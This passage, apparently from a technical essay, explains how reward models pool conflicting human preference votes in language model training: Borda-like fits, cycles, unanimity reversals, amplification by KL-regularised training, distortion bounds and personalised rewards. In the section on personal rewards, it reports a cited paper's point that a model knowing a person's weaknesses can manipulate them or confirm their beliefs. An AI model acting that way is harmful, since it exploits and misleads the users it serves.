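In the example with 55 and 45 per cent, B does 45 points better than A against C. Against any other opponent, A does 5 points better than B, if we count a response as splitting the votes evenly with itself. For instance, A gets 55 per cent against B, while B gets 50 against itself. The two effects balance when C makes up one-tenth of the draws. The fit puts A first if C appears less often than that, and B first if C appears more often. The frequency of C therefore decides the winner, even though C is nobody's favourite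 and no annotator has changed their mind.

Developers don't usually set these frequencies deliberately. The responses come from language models, which tend to produce many versions of the same few answers. If a model writes at least ten paraphrases of A or B for every version of C, A comes first. Paraphrases are harder to detect than exact duplicates, which are easy to remove. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy, due to Ariel Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to responses in crowded regions of the space of possible answers. The developer must choose how to measure the distance between answers, and that choice can change the weights.

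Leaving out a pair altogether can even hide a preference that every annotator shares. Suppose annotators compare A with B and A with C but never B with C. A wins 55 per cent of the votes each time, so the fit puts it 0.20 above both B and C. B and C then get equal scores, although every annotator prefers B to C. Rawat makes the general point that votes determine differences in reward only for the comparisons the data cover.

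A real reward model would probably not leave B and C exactly equal, because a neural network also learns from votes on similar responses to other prompts. But this means it can't set each response's score independently, as the Borda theorem requires. If the score is a weighted sum of features such as length and politeness, the fit only has to match the average features of the winners, rather than each response's wins. For example, the winning answers must be as long on average as the model predicts. Such a model can depart from the Borda order and even reverse a unanimous preference.

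The theorem therefore describes what training pushes a reward model toward when votes conflict, but it describes the scores of any particular model less exactly. We can apply it most confidently to prompts that have many votes on a varied set of responses, when the network is flexible enough to fit those votes.

### Votes that go round in a circle

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses a pool with the same cycle as Ana, Ben and Cleo's votes. The first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by a two-thirds majority.

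A vote share of two-thirds corresponds to a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. To match all three shares, the gaps would have to satisfy

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08

But the left-hand side is always zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the paper, the cycle sum is the sum of the gaps implied by the votes. Scores can match the votes only if the cycle sum is zero for every set of three responses. As with the friends' votes, the best fit gives all three responses the same score.

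We can measure the model's error by comparing the average log probability it assigns to the votes with the average under the true shares. These averages are about −0.693 for the model, which predicts even splits, and −0.637 for the true shares. The difference, 0.057, is the model's excess loss.

The paper's main result is that the excess loss always splits exactly into two parts. One part comes from detail that the reward model loses because it can't tell some responses apart. The other comes from disagreement that no single set of scores could express, even with all the remaining detail. In the paper's example, each response is described by two yes-or-no features. The first response has only the first feature, the second has only the second, and the third has both.

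A reward model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third, so it pools the votes on them. The second response gets a third of the votes against the first and two-thirds against the third, which averages to an even split. Every comparison is then even, so equal scores fit perfectly, and the model's whole excess loss of 0.057 is lost detail. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses and loses no detail, but the votes it has to fit now form a cycle, which its scores can't reproduce. Its excess loss is also 0.057, and all of it is disagreement.

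Making a representation more detailed never increases the lost detail, provided it keeps the distinctions that the less detailed one made. The paper also proves a lower limit on the disagreement, which depends on the size of the cycle sums. In the three-response example, the limit is 0.018 and the actual disagreement is 0.057. As a representation becomes more detailed and approaches the true vote shares, more of the cycles in those shares must appear in what the model can distinguish.

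The paper tests these predictions on simulated votes and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbots' replies in multi-turn conversations). The researchers turned the ratings and rankings into pairwise vote shares and used a pretrained model to convert each joke, type of sushi or reply into a list of numbers. They then varied how much of this information the scores could use, giving items the same score when the available information didn't distinguish them. On all three datasets, adding information reduced lost detail and increased disagreement. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

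Extra detail in a representation can never increase the total loss when the scores are free and fully fitted to the same votes, although the paper concludes that a representation can be too rich. A model that has just learned to distinguish two jokes can still give both the score they shared before, and so predict the votes exactly as well as it did. If the total loss rises, either the fitting is incomplete or the researchers did not choose the scores to minimise the loss at each level of detail. The second explanation applies to their tests of direct preference optimisation, where they kept the trained language model fixed and averaged its implied scores within each group of identical-looking items. The split itself is exact, and a developer can use it to see whether a richer model or a different kind of model would help, but it isn't a reason to prefer a cruder model.

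The researchers also simulated ten rounds of refitting the reward and then shifting the supply of responses towards those with high scores. The total excess loss rose from round to round. They also proved that such a process can settle only when all the remaining responses have equal scores, since otherwise the next round would shift the supply again. So we can't assume that repeated training will find a good compromise between detail and disagreement.

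### How common cycles are

A cycle sum can be nonzero without a Condorcet cycle. Suppose y beats z, z beats w and y beats w, each with 70 per cent of the votes. The majorities form a clear ranking, but the cycle sum in log-odds is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85. The disagreement in Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench may therefore come from majorities whose sizes are inconsistent with each other, with few or no Condorcet cycles.

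Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can reproduce the direction of every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. In their model, each of at least three annotators has a strict ranking, and fixed weights determine the chances of each ranking, as in the earlier pool of 10,000 annotators. They show that the chance of finding no cycle falls towards zero exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They take this to mean that reward models can't fully capture human preferences.

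The theorem is correct, but the conclusion is too strong, because a single cycle among thousands of possible ones is enough to satisfy the theorem. Like the three random voters choosing among three dishes, three annotators who rank responses at random produce a cycle on about 6 per cent of sets of three. A hundred responses form 161,700 such sets, about 9,000 of which will contain a cycle on average. At least one cycle is therefore practically certain, although the great majority of sets have none.

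The cycles in this model also depend on having few annotators. With 10,000 annotators, as in the earlier pool, the votes fitted the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. If the responses have unequal weights and we keep adding annotators, the majority on each pair eventually favors the response with the larger weight, and the cycles disappear. Under the theorem, cycles become certain as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites it as if they became certain as the number of annotators grows.

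Measured frequencies are harder to find, and some of them don't involve people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for cycles in the results of MMLU, a test of language models in 57 subjects. The "voters" are six measures of performance, including accuracy, running time and length of output. For each subject, the researchers searched every set of three measures for three language models whose majority results formed a cycle. They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Speed and accuracy often favour different models, so the result illustrates how conflicting criteria produce cycles. Annotators who weigh accuracy against brevity could produce them in the same way. But a subject counted if even one of its 20 sets of measures produced a cycle, so we can't infer from this figure how often a typical set of three would do so.

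A single language model can also produce cycles when researchers ask it for repeated judgments. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes these cycles to pooling choices that follow several competing orderings, like those of the diner whose ranking changes each day. Its statistical model allows for more than one ordering and can recover them from the pooled choices. If this explanation is right, even votes from a single source can form a pool that no single score fits.

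Counting cycles among human annotators is difficult because most pairs get very few votes. Suppose annotators are evenly divided on all three pairs in a set of three items, and each pair gets one vote from a different person. The three votes will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Majorities form cycles just as often with any larger odd number of votes per pair, if every vote comes from a different person. A developer who found cycles in a quarter of such sets would have learned only that opinion was close to evenly split. Showing that a cycle is real requires three majorities that are each too large to be explained by chance, which takes dozens of votes on each pair even when the true shares are two-thirds.

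### A budget limit and a single score

Becker's market and a reward model can both look coherent when the individuals behind them are not. The fit in Becker's market depends only on the mean share of income that shoppers spend on each good. A reward model's fit depends only on how many comparisons each response wins, provided that every pair is compared equally often and each response's score is fitted freely. Very different pools of annotators can therefore produce the same scores.

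The coherence has a different source in each case, however. Becker's budget limits what shoppers can buy, so a shopkeeper could see the regularity by counting the remaining stock, without any theory of utility. Annotators' votes can be split in any proportions, including ones that form a cycle. The single score constrains only the model fitted to the votes, so the model's predictions always form a ranking, even when the votes are cyclic and counting them would show no such ranking.

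This is clearest when people choose at random. Becker's shoppers still produce a regular demand curve, whereas annotators' votes vary only by chance around even splits. A reward model will still rank the responses. With 100 random votes on a pair, chance alone typically creates a score gap of about 0.2, the same as a genuine 55 per cent majority would.

As long as mean spending shares stay constant, Peck's formula matches the shoppers' average purchases at every price and income. A fitted reward model has to match only each response's total wins, and in the example with 55 and 45 per cent it was wrong by 18 points on every pair. The scores alone don't show how well the model fits, but an engineer can check by comparing its predictions with the vote share on each pair. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so the model has to match 45 vote shares with only nine independent score gaps. If it matches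 them all closely, the votes lie near a single scale. Even then, the annotators may have no rankings of their own, as in the pool where 71 per cent had cyclic preferences and the fit was perfect.

A poor fit can be evidence against a shared ranking, but that depends on how the model fails. Suppose every annotator ranks three responses in the order a, b, c, and each has a 30 per cent chance of clicking the wrong button on any pair. The votes on every pair then split about 70 to 30. Fitted to these votes, the Bradley–Terry model predicts 64 per cent for a over b, 64 per cent for b over c and 76 per cent for a over c. All three predictions are wrong by about 6 points, although the annotators agree completely on the ranking and the scores are in the right order. The model fails only because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when the gap between responses is larger.

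Some vote shares rule out a much wider range of explanations. If all annotators shared one ranking and were right more than half the time on every pair, the majorities would follow that ranking, so a well-established Condorcet cycle can't come from such a pool. The votes of the 55 and 45 per cent groups contain no cycle, but they are almost as informative. A majority prefers A to B and everyone prefers B to C, so any shared scale would have to put A further above C than B is. If larger gaps meant fewer mistakes, A would beat C at least as often as B does. But B beats C every time, and A beats C only 55 per cent of the time. No shared set of scores can explain this under the Bradley–Terry formula or any other with that property.

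Si raised the remaining possibility, that annotators share a ranking but find some pairs harder to compare than others. Perhaps B and C differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, while A takes a different approach to the question. Pooled votes can't rule this out, but showing A and C to the same annotators again would help.

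## How a pooled reward can mislead the model trained on it

Developers train language models on the scores of a fitted reward model, so an error in the scores can become an error in what a chatbot tells its users. At a minimum, if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response should get the higher score. Voting theorists call this requirement unanimity, or Pareto optimality. Every standard voting rule satisfies it, as Halpern and colleagues point out, but a fitted reward may not.

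### When a unanimous judgment is safe

Suppose every annotator has a ranking and compares every pair of responses, and the model can give each response any score. If everyone ranks a above b, then anyone who prefers b to some third response also prefers a to that response. So a wins at least as many votes as b against each other response, and it wins every vote against b. Therefore a has the higher Borda score, and under these conditions the fitted scores follow the Borda order.

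The argument breaks down if annotators have no rankings. For example, every annotator in a pool might compare four responses and prefer a to b, b to c, b to d, c to a, d to a, and c to d. Response b wins two of its comparisons and a wins only one, so b scores higher, although every annotator prefers a to b. The best fit puts b and c level, 1.10 above a and d, and predicts that b would beat a in 75 per cent of votes, when it would actually lose all of them.

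Nobody has found a pool in which everyone shares a cycle like this, and the evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences at all is weak. But with more responses, a cyclic minority is enough. With twelve responses, for example, some annotators might prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to each of the other ten, and each of those ten to *a*, while everyone else ranks the responses with *a* immediately above *b*. In each ranking, *a* wins one more comparison than *b*, while in each cyclic annotator's preferences, *b* wins nine more than *a*. Once more than a tenth of the pool is cyclic, *b* scores higher even though every annotator prefers *a* to *b*.

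Missing comparisons can do the same damage even when every annotator is coherent. Suppose a third of the pool ranks four responses, from best to worst, as c, a, b, d, another third as d, c, a, b, and the last third as a, b, d, c. Everyone ranks a directly above b. But the developer collects votes on only three pairs, and c beats a, d beats c, and b beats d, each by two to one. The reward model matches these votes exactly with a gap of log 2, or 0.69, for each pair, which puts b 2.08 above a. It therefore predicts that b would win 89 per cent of votes against a, when b would actually win none.

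This is the learned reward's closest equivalent to Kirman's Pareto-inconsistent representative consumer, who also matched everything observed and still preferred the situation that everyone disliked. More data help more here than in economics. Jerison's representative consumers could match a group's demand at all prices and still disagree with every member. With a learned reward, votes on every pair would put a back above b, provided each annotator has a consistent ranking and the model can score each option independently.

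### Scores built from features

A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so engineers can't fit a separate score for each one. In the simplest design, engineers freeze a pretrained network, treat its output as a list of features, and fit one weight per feature. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted this way can reverse a unanimous judgment even when every annotator has a ranking and compares every pair.

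Their construction uses three responses, a, b and c, and a near-copy of each. The table gives a numerical version with two features, which we can think of as detail and warmth. Both are measured relative to c.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| a2 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| b | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| b2 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| c | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
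| c2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.04 |

Two-thirds of the annotators value warmth three times as much as detail, so they rank the responses, from best to worst, a, a2, b, b2, c2, c. The other third don't care about warmth and want as little detail as possible, so they rank them c2, c, b2, b, a2, a. The two groups disagree on 14 of the 15 pairs. Both prefer c2 to c, yet the fitted scores rank c2 last.

The votes on a, b and c split two to one on each pair, so evenly spaced scores fit them best. Detail alone gives this spacing because the three responses have 2, 1 and 0 units of it. Warmth would raise a and b by the same amount and make the spacing uneven, so the best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.42 and warmth less than 0.09. Response c2 then loses 0.042 for its missing detail and gains only 0.004 for its extra warmth. The fit can raise c2's score only by changing the weights, which would make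 its predictions worse on the other pairs, whereas with free scores it could have raised c2 directly.

Ge and colleagues gave the larger group equal weights on the two features, but those weights would make that group prefer c to c2. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof contains an incorrect set of weights and that the theorem holds once they are corrected. The weights of 1 and 3 used above are one possible correction.

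The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry fit and many similar ones. Reducing each pair to a majority label first, as many developers do, doesn't avoid the problem. Ge and colleagues proved that any method whose output is a weighted sum of features, and which uses only the winner of each pair, violates unanimity for some pool. They also found a rule that satisfies unanimity and is consistent with majority rankings, but it doesn't use the usual fitting procedure.

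### Disputed comparisons as a budget

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the reversal to a limit on the total size of the weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction makes some of the recorded votes very improbable, so disputed pairs keep the weights small. If there are enough of these pairs, pointing in enough directions, they limit the total size of the weights. Within that limit, fitting favors the weights that improve the predictions most, and the largest improvements come on common kinds of comparison and on pairs of very different responses. In the table, a and c differ by two units of detail, while c2 and c differ by only a tenth of a unit of detail and by even less in warmth.

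Limiting the size of a reward model's weights can make it reverse one of a single annotator's preferences. Suppose she values warmth ten times as much as detail. Response a has one unit of detail and no warmth, b has neither, and c has 0.05 units more warmth than b but 0.05 less detail. She ranks them a, c, b. If the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, the best fit puts almost all the weight on detail, because two of the three comparisons involve a, which has far more detail than the others. The model then ranks them a, b, c, placing b above c when she prefers c.

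Even without an explicit limit on the weights, four responses are enough for the fitted reward to reverse a unanimous preference. The example below applies Hollender and Kraiczy's general construction to linear scores. Compared with a plain answer, a second answer has 1.52 more units of detail and 2.04 fewer of warmth, and a third has 1.88 more of detail and 2.76 fewer of warmth. A fourth has very slightly more of both than the plain answer. Two-thirds of the annotators care only about detail and one-third only about warmth, so they all prefer the fourth answer to the plain one. The best fit gives both features a weight of about −1. These weights reproduce the majority's order for the first three answers, because each gain in detail came with a larger loss of warmth. But they also give the fourth answer a lower score than the plain one, because it has more detail and more warmth.

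More flexible reward models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for scores given by a polynomial of any fixed degree, again with two features and three annotators. They add responses until no other polynomial of that degree can fit the votes as well as the one that slopes the wrong way. Their construction needs 8 responses for a quadratic and 112 for a polynomial of degree ten. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer and a suitable limit on the size of the weights, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

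So for any fixed model size, some dataset can make the model reverse unanimous judgments. But the dataset constructed for neural networks grows quickly with the size of the network, from 27 responses when the hidden layer has two units to about 1.5 billion when it has a thousand. A smaller dataset might have the same effect, but the proof is no reason to expect a large network to reverse unanimous judgments on ordinary data.

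Changing the data can restore unanimity for linear scores. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity always holds when at least two annotators have different tastes and the differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions. With such data, how badly weights of a given size fit an annotator depends only on the angle between them and the annotator's own weights. If the fitted weights reversed a judgment that every annotator shared, turning them could bring them closer to every annotator's weights at once, so they could not have been the best fit.

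It is easy to make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before fitting. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. Both conditions matter, because the guarantee can fail when the lengths vary with direction, even if the directions are evenly spread.

Hollender and Kraiczy had in mind a use where the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Three principles will often all favor the same answer, whereas large pools of people rarely agree completely. A reward that prefers the less helpful and more harmful of two answers would be hard to defend.

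Nasipuri and colleagues looked for reversals in real rankings from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups discussing a political question. In each group, five people had ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 of these small elections, turned each statement into a list of 768 numbers with a standard text-embedding model, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. It reversed 2.24 per cent of the unanimous judgments and 22.7 per cent of the other majority judgments. Their own method also produces a linear reward but penalises reversals directly. Its reward reversed 0.44 and 1.72 per cent respectively.

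The features therefore allowed a much better set of weights than the usual fit found. Both figures come from statements used in the fitting, so they don't show how well either reward would do on new ones. Five people ranking at random would agree unanimously on one pair in 16. The reported percentages imply that roughly a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so most of that agreement was probably real. This is evidence of reversals on human data, but it comes from a small linear model on frozen features. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical, and none of the three papers tests a reward model as large as the ones companies deploy.

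### Training turns small gaps into large ones

In the table above, c scores only 0.04 higher than c2. Whether a gap that small does harm depends on how strongly the next stage of training responds to scores.

Write p₀(y) for the probability that the language model gives response y before this stage, and p(y) for the probability afterwards. Training aims to maximise

Σ p(y)·r(y) − β · Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/p₀(y))

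The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. A small increase in p(y) changes the total at the rate r(y) − β·log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − β. As with the representative consumer behind the logit formula, this rate must be the same for every response at the best mixture. It follows that

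p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls this result the foundation of direct preference optimisation.

If two responses start out equally likely, training makes the higher-scoring one exp(gap/β) times as likely as the other, where the gap is the difference between their scores. When β is 1, a response that won 70 of 100 votes ends up with 70 per cent of the probability. When β is 0.1, the same response becomes almost 4,800 times as likely as the other.

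In the pool where 55 per cent of annotators ranked A, B, C and 45 per cent ranked B, C, A, the fit put B ahead of A by 0.53. At a β of 0.1, that makes B about 200 times (exp(5.3)) as likely as A, so the majority who preferred A will almost never see it. In the four-response pool with cyclic annotators, the gap of 1.10 makes b about 59,000 times as likely as a, even though every annotator preferred a to b. Even when two answers are equally good, a hundred random votes typically produce a gap of about 0.2, which makes one answer about seven times as likely as the other.

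A developer wants this magnification when the votes reflect a shared judgment and some wrong clicks. But the formula has the same effect when the minority really prefers the other answer.

The formula describes the ideal result of training, which real training only approximates, but its general tendency is visible in practice. Halpern and colleagues cite research on "preference collapse", in which stronger optimisation concentrates a model on a few favoured responses, and studies that found less varied output after such training. This failure has the most support from language models in actual use, though a narrower range of answers doesn't by itself show that the pooled scores were wrong.

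### How far below the best average

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much a population can lose in this way. They describe the reward model as belonging to a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's votes. They compare what real users get from a model trained for this mythical user with the most they could have got.

In their setup, each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1. A user votes for y over z with probability

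1 / (1 + exp(−k·(u(y) − u(z))))

where k measures how sharply votes respond to differences in utility. An alignment method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility it delivers, in the worst case over all populations. The number of votes is unlimited, so none of the loss comes from having too little data. Gölz and colleagues treat one prompt at a time and assume that the language model can learn any mixture of responses.

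Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose k = 4.6, so that a user choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the worst 1 per cent of the time. Suppose also that 4.5 per cent of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.02. Votes between any two responses then split evenly, even though the special response has an average utility of 0.045 and the others 0.019. If each user votes only once, a method can only guess which response is special, and with a large number of responses it will probably guess wrong.

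| Method | Worst-case distortion | At k = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one vote per user | at least about k/2 | at least 2.34 |
| Reward model, no limit on drift | at least about k for large k, at most of order k² | at most 5.5 |
| Reward model, limited drift | can grow exponentially with k | no general guarantee |
| Nash learning, with or without limited drift | about k/2 | 2.34 |

Nash learning from human feedback, in the last row, trains the language model without scores until no alternative within the same drift limit would beat it in more than half of votes. No method can therefore guarantee a better worst case from one anonymous vote per user.

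The exponential loss arises in a population like the following. Of the users, 96 per cent value response c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 4 per cent value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. If c makes up 99 per cent of the responses drawn for comparison, nearly all votes on a or b compare it with c. With k at 4.6, b wins 4.9 per cent of its votes against c and a wins 4.6 per cent, so b gets the higher score. In direct votes between the two, a would beat b by 70 per cent to 30, but the developer rarely collects such votes.

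This matters only if the language model cannot learn to give c, the response with the highest score and the highest average utility. Suppose that before training the model splits its answers between a and b and almost never produces c, and that the limit on drift keeps c rare. Training then moves the model from a to b, and average utility ends up near 0.04 when it could have been about 0.21. With sharper votes the loss is much greater. If k is 10, a more extreme population of the same kind gets less than a six-hundredth of the achievable utility. But a k of 10 means that a user picks the worst response over the best only once in about 22,000 votes, which is hard to believe given the erratic ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms.

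The example also depends on annotators judging responses quite unlike those the language model produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. If the compared responses come from the same distribution as the model's own answers, and the developer limits extreme scores, the distortion grows only in proportion to k, the best possible rate. With a mismatch, it grows roughly in proportion to k times B for a representative range of drift penalties, where B is a limit on how far the two distributions differ on a logarithmic scale.

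This substantially weakens the case against reward models as such, and it gives developers a reason to collect votes on their own model's answers instead of reusing votes on another model's. Both papers' results are worst-case bounds. Measuring the distortion of a real chatbot would require knowing its users' utilities on a common scale, which votes don't record.

### New annotators and new responses

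A reward model has to work for people whose preferences were not collected and on responses that nobody compared. Its scores depend on whose preferences were pooled and which responses they compared, so it may not generalise to new people or new responses.

A change in the mix of annotators can sharply reverse the model's preference. If the group that ranks A, B, C grows from 55 to 75 per cent of annotators, A's reward moves from 0.53 below B's to 0.42 above it. At a β of 0.1, a language model trained on the first pool gives B about 200 times as often as A, while one trained on the second gives A about 64 times as often as B. If a developer recruited annotators from the second population and released the model to the first, it would almost always give the wrong answer, as judged by the same fitting rule applied to its users. Kirman's representative household failed in the same way when a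 tax redistributed money.

Shifts of this kind occur in real annotation data. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict changed for nearly a fifth of prompts. They didn't train a reward model on the ratings, but removing those annotators would have changed the verdicts such a model learned from.

The choice of responses to compare matters just as much, and training changes which responses the model produces. With the 55 and 45 per cent groups, B led only because C appeared in a third of the draws. After training at a β of 0.1, a model that began with equal chances of A, B and C gives B more than 99 per cent of the time and C almost never. If the developer draws new comparisons from that model and collects enough votes to fit the scores again, C appears too rarely to keep B ahead, and A leads by 0.20, although nobody's preferences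 have changed. If the developer trained the original model again on the new scores, it would give A about seven times as often as B.

Chatbot Arena ranks deployed language models with the same Bradley–Terry fit, so Gölz and colleagues apply their results to it. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could be about k times less useful to the average visitor than another model on the site. If the site chooses pairs in certain correlated ways, there is no limit to the difference. They find this concerning because Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. They don't show that any particular ranking is wrong. But several chatbots moved up or down when the site adjusted for length and formatting, which is direct evidence that a ranking of deployed systems can depend on how the analyst models the votes.

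Training also moves a language model towards responses unlike any that annotators compared. In the example where the fit gave both detail and warmth a weight of about −1, every large gain in detail had come with a loss of warmth, so the votes gave little information about answers that lacked both. A language model trained on those scores can produce such answers and is rewarded for them. It would become curt and uninformative until the penalty for drifting from the original model stopped it, and every annotator would prefer the original. A few votes comparing answers from before and after training would reveal the problem.

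## Learning values without merging the annotators

A pooled reward that matches no annotator may still be a fair compromise, and a developer who releases one chatbot to everyone needs some compromise. If one flatmate wants the thermostat at 17 degrees and the other wants it at 21, they can reasonably settle on 19, even though neither ranks it first. A social welfare function isn't any one person's ranking either, and Dow and Werlang showed that in many economies the representative consumer's preferences match such a function.

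The flatmates can defend their choice because they know what rule they used, each of them counted equally, and they would have chosen a higher setting if both had wanted one. A pooled Bradley–Terry score meets these conditions poorly. It follows the Borda rule, but the outcome also depends on which responses the developer compared. Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of political groups from 1,519 questions in American opinion surveys. On 306 questions, changing how often each option came up for comparison could change the Borda order, and on 136 it could change the winner. Developers rarely state how much weight each annotator gets, although one who casts 500 votes counts ten times as much as one who casts 50. A reward built from features can also reverse a judgment that every annotator shares.

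An average of people's own scores would be easier to defend. Suppose Quentin scores y at 3 and z at 1, while Rosa scores y at 0 and z at 1. A rule that ranks responses by their lowest score, to protect whoever is worst off, picks z. But votes reveal only the differences between a person's scores, so Rosa's could equally be 10 and 11, and the same rule would then pick y. The average puts y ahead by 0.5 in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that if a rule combines people's scores for one response at a time, only a weighted sum avoids depending on score levels that votes don't reveal. They favour equal weights but call the choice a social and policy question, since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

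Even with equal weights, careful annotators have more influence, because the Bradley–Terry model measures the strength of a preference by how reliably someone votes for it. If two annotators like y equally but one clicks the wrong button 5 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, their score gaps are 2.94 and 0.85, so the careful annotator counts about three and a half times as much.

### The case for personal rewards

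Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should stop looking for a single reward function for everyone. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful caveats, a model trained on their pooled preferences gives everyone direct answers. If the same split holds for formality and length, and the three preferences are independent, only 22 per cent of users would get what they prefer on all three.

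Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, because the minority gains and the majority loses nothing. That is plausible for tone and length, where one user's answer hardly affects anyone else. The paper also cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text generation. These gains are good evidence that a user's history helps a model produce text that suits them, but weaker evidence that anyone can learn their values from votes.

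Gârbacea acknowledges that a model that knows a person's weaknesses can manipulate them. It can also confirm what they already believe, reveal their politics or health from apparently harmless preferences, and make them so comfortable with their current values that they never revise them. But Gârbacea argues that pooling also does harm, because it weakens public debate, and cites research in which prolonged use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70 per cent.

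Under the proposed "bounded personalization", style, tone and level of detail would vary between users, factual accuracy and safety would not, and value-laden topics would need extra safeguards. But someone must decide for everyone where the bounds lie, and people disagree about that too. Personal rewards therefore remove the need to compromise on style, but not on many of the most disputed questions. Shirali and colleagues also think a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

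### Giving each response a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that needs only ordinary anonymous votes. Their distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores, to reflect whatever affects the votes but is missing from the data. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and predicts

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

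where Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below t. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, a wins about 92 per cent of votes. If both standard deviations are 2, it wins about 64 per cent. Another version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate.

The researchers tested both on a public dataset from Anthropic. For half the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful response, and for the other half the more harmless one. The model's data did not include which instruction applied to each vote. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for each response. With the bell-curve version, this share was 89 per cent for the helpfulness votes alone and 77 per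 cent for the harmlessness votes, but only 53 per cent for the mixture, a sign that the votes depended on information missing from the data.

They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed votes scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. The version with evenly spaced scores did worse when judged by its average scores, at 32.1 per cent. But the figure fell to 13.4 per cent when the researchers ranked answers by the first percentile of each range, a nearly worst-case score. The model picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary reward model. The improvement therefore came from caution about disputed answers, with a small loss in helpfulness.

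The formula treats the scores of two responses as independent draws, although the same person judges both. Suppose half the annotators score a response and its near-copy at about 2, the other half score both at about 0, and everyone puts the original ahead by 0.1. Each response's scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so the formula predicts that the original wins only 53 per cent of votes, but it wins them all. A wide range is also ambiguous, because it could reflect a conflict of values, unclear instructions or annotators who change their minds.

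### Groups and individuals

If the data show which votes came from the same person, a developer can use a mixture model to look for groups of like-minded annotators. The model assumes that there are a few types of annotator, each with its own scores, and estimates the scores, the size of each group and the chance that a given annotator belongs to it. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which is about unreliable annotators, describes an earlier model that amounts to a mixture of two groups with exactly opposite scores. The group with reversed scores might be careless workers or a minority who want the opposite of what the majority wants, so a developer who removes it to clean up the data could be silencing that minority.

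When the annotator types are known, Shirali and colleagues have a simple way to estimate the average score. The developer asks one person of each type to compare the same two responses, y and z, and keeps the result only if they all agree. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person whose score for y exceeds their score for z by g has odds of exp(g) of choosing y. If two types have gaps of 2 and −1, the odds of both choosing y rather than both choosing z are exp(2) × exp(−1) = exp(1). The logarithm of this is 1, and dividing by the number of types, two, gives the average gap of 0.5.

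They tested this with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model's ranking agreed with the true average on 93.9 per cent of test pairs, compared with 89.6 per cent for ordinary pooling. The method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any similar method that trains the language model directly must also discard those comparisons if it is to find the right answer reliably. Their alternative is to fit a reward model for each type and average the results, which uses all the data but takes more computation to train and more space to store.

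A personal reward model treats each user as a separate type. The usual motivation, given in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), is that a pooled model satisfies neither a user who prefers formal answers nor one who prefers casual ones. Personal models need labelled comparisons from each user. *PerSPL* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a new user labels a small set of comparisons and the model adapts to them. No one can collect thousands of comparisons from every user, so most designs share information between users by learning a few directions in which responses can differ, then estimating how much each user cares about each direction.

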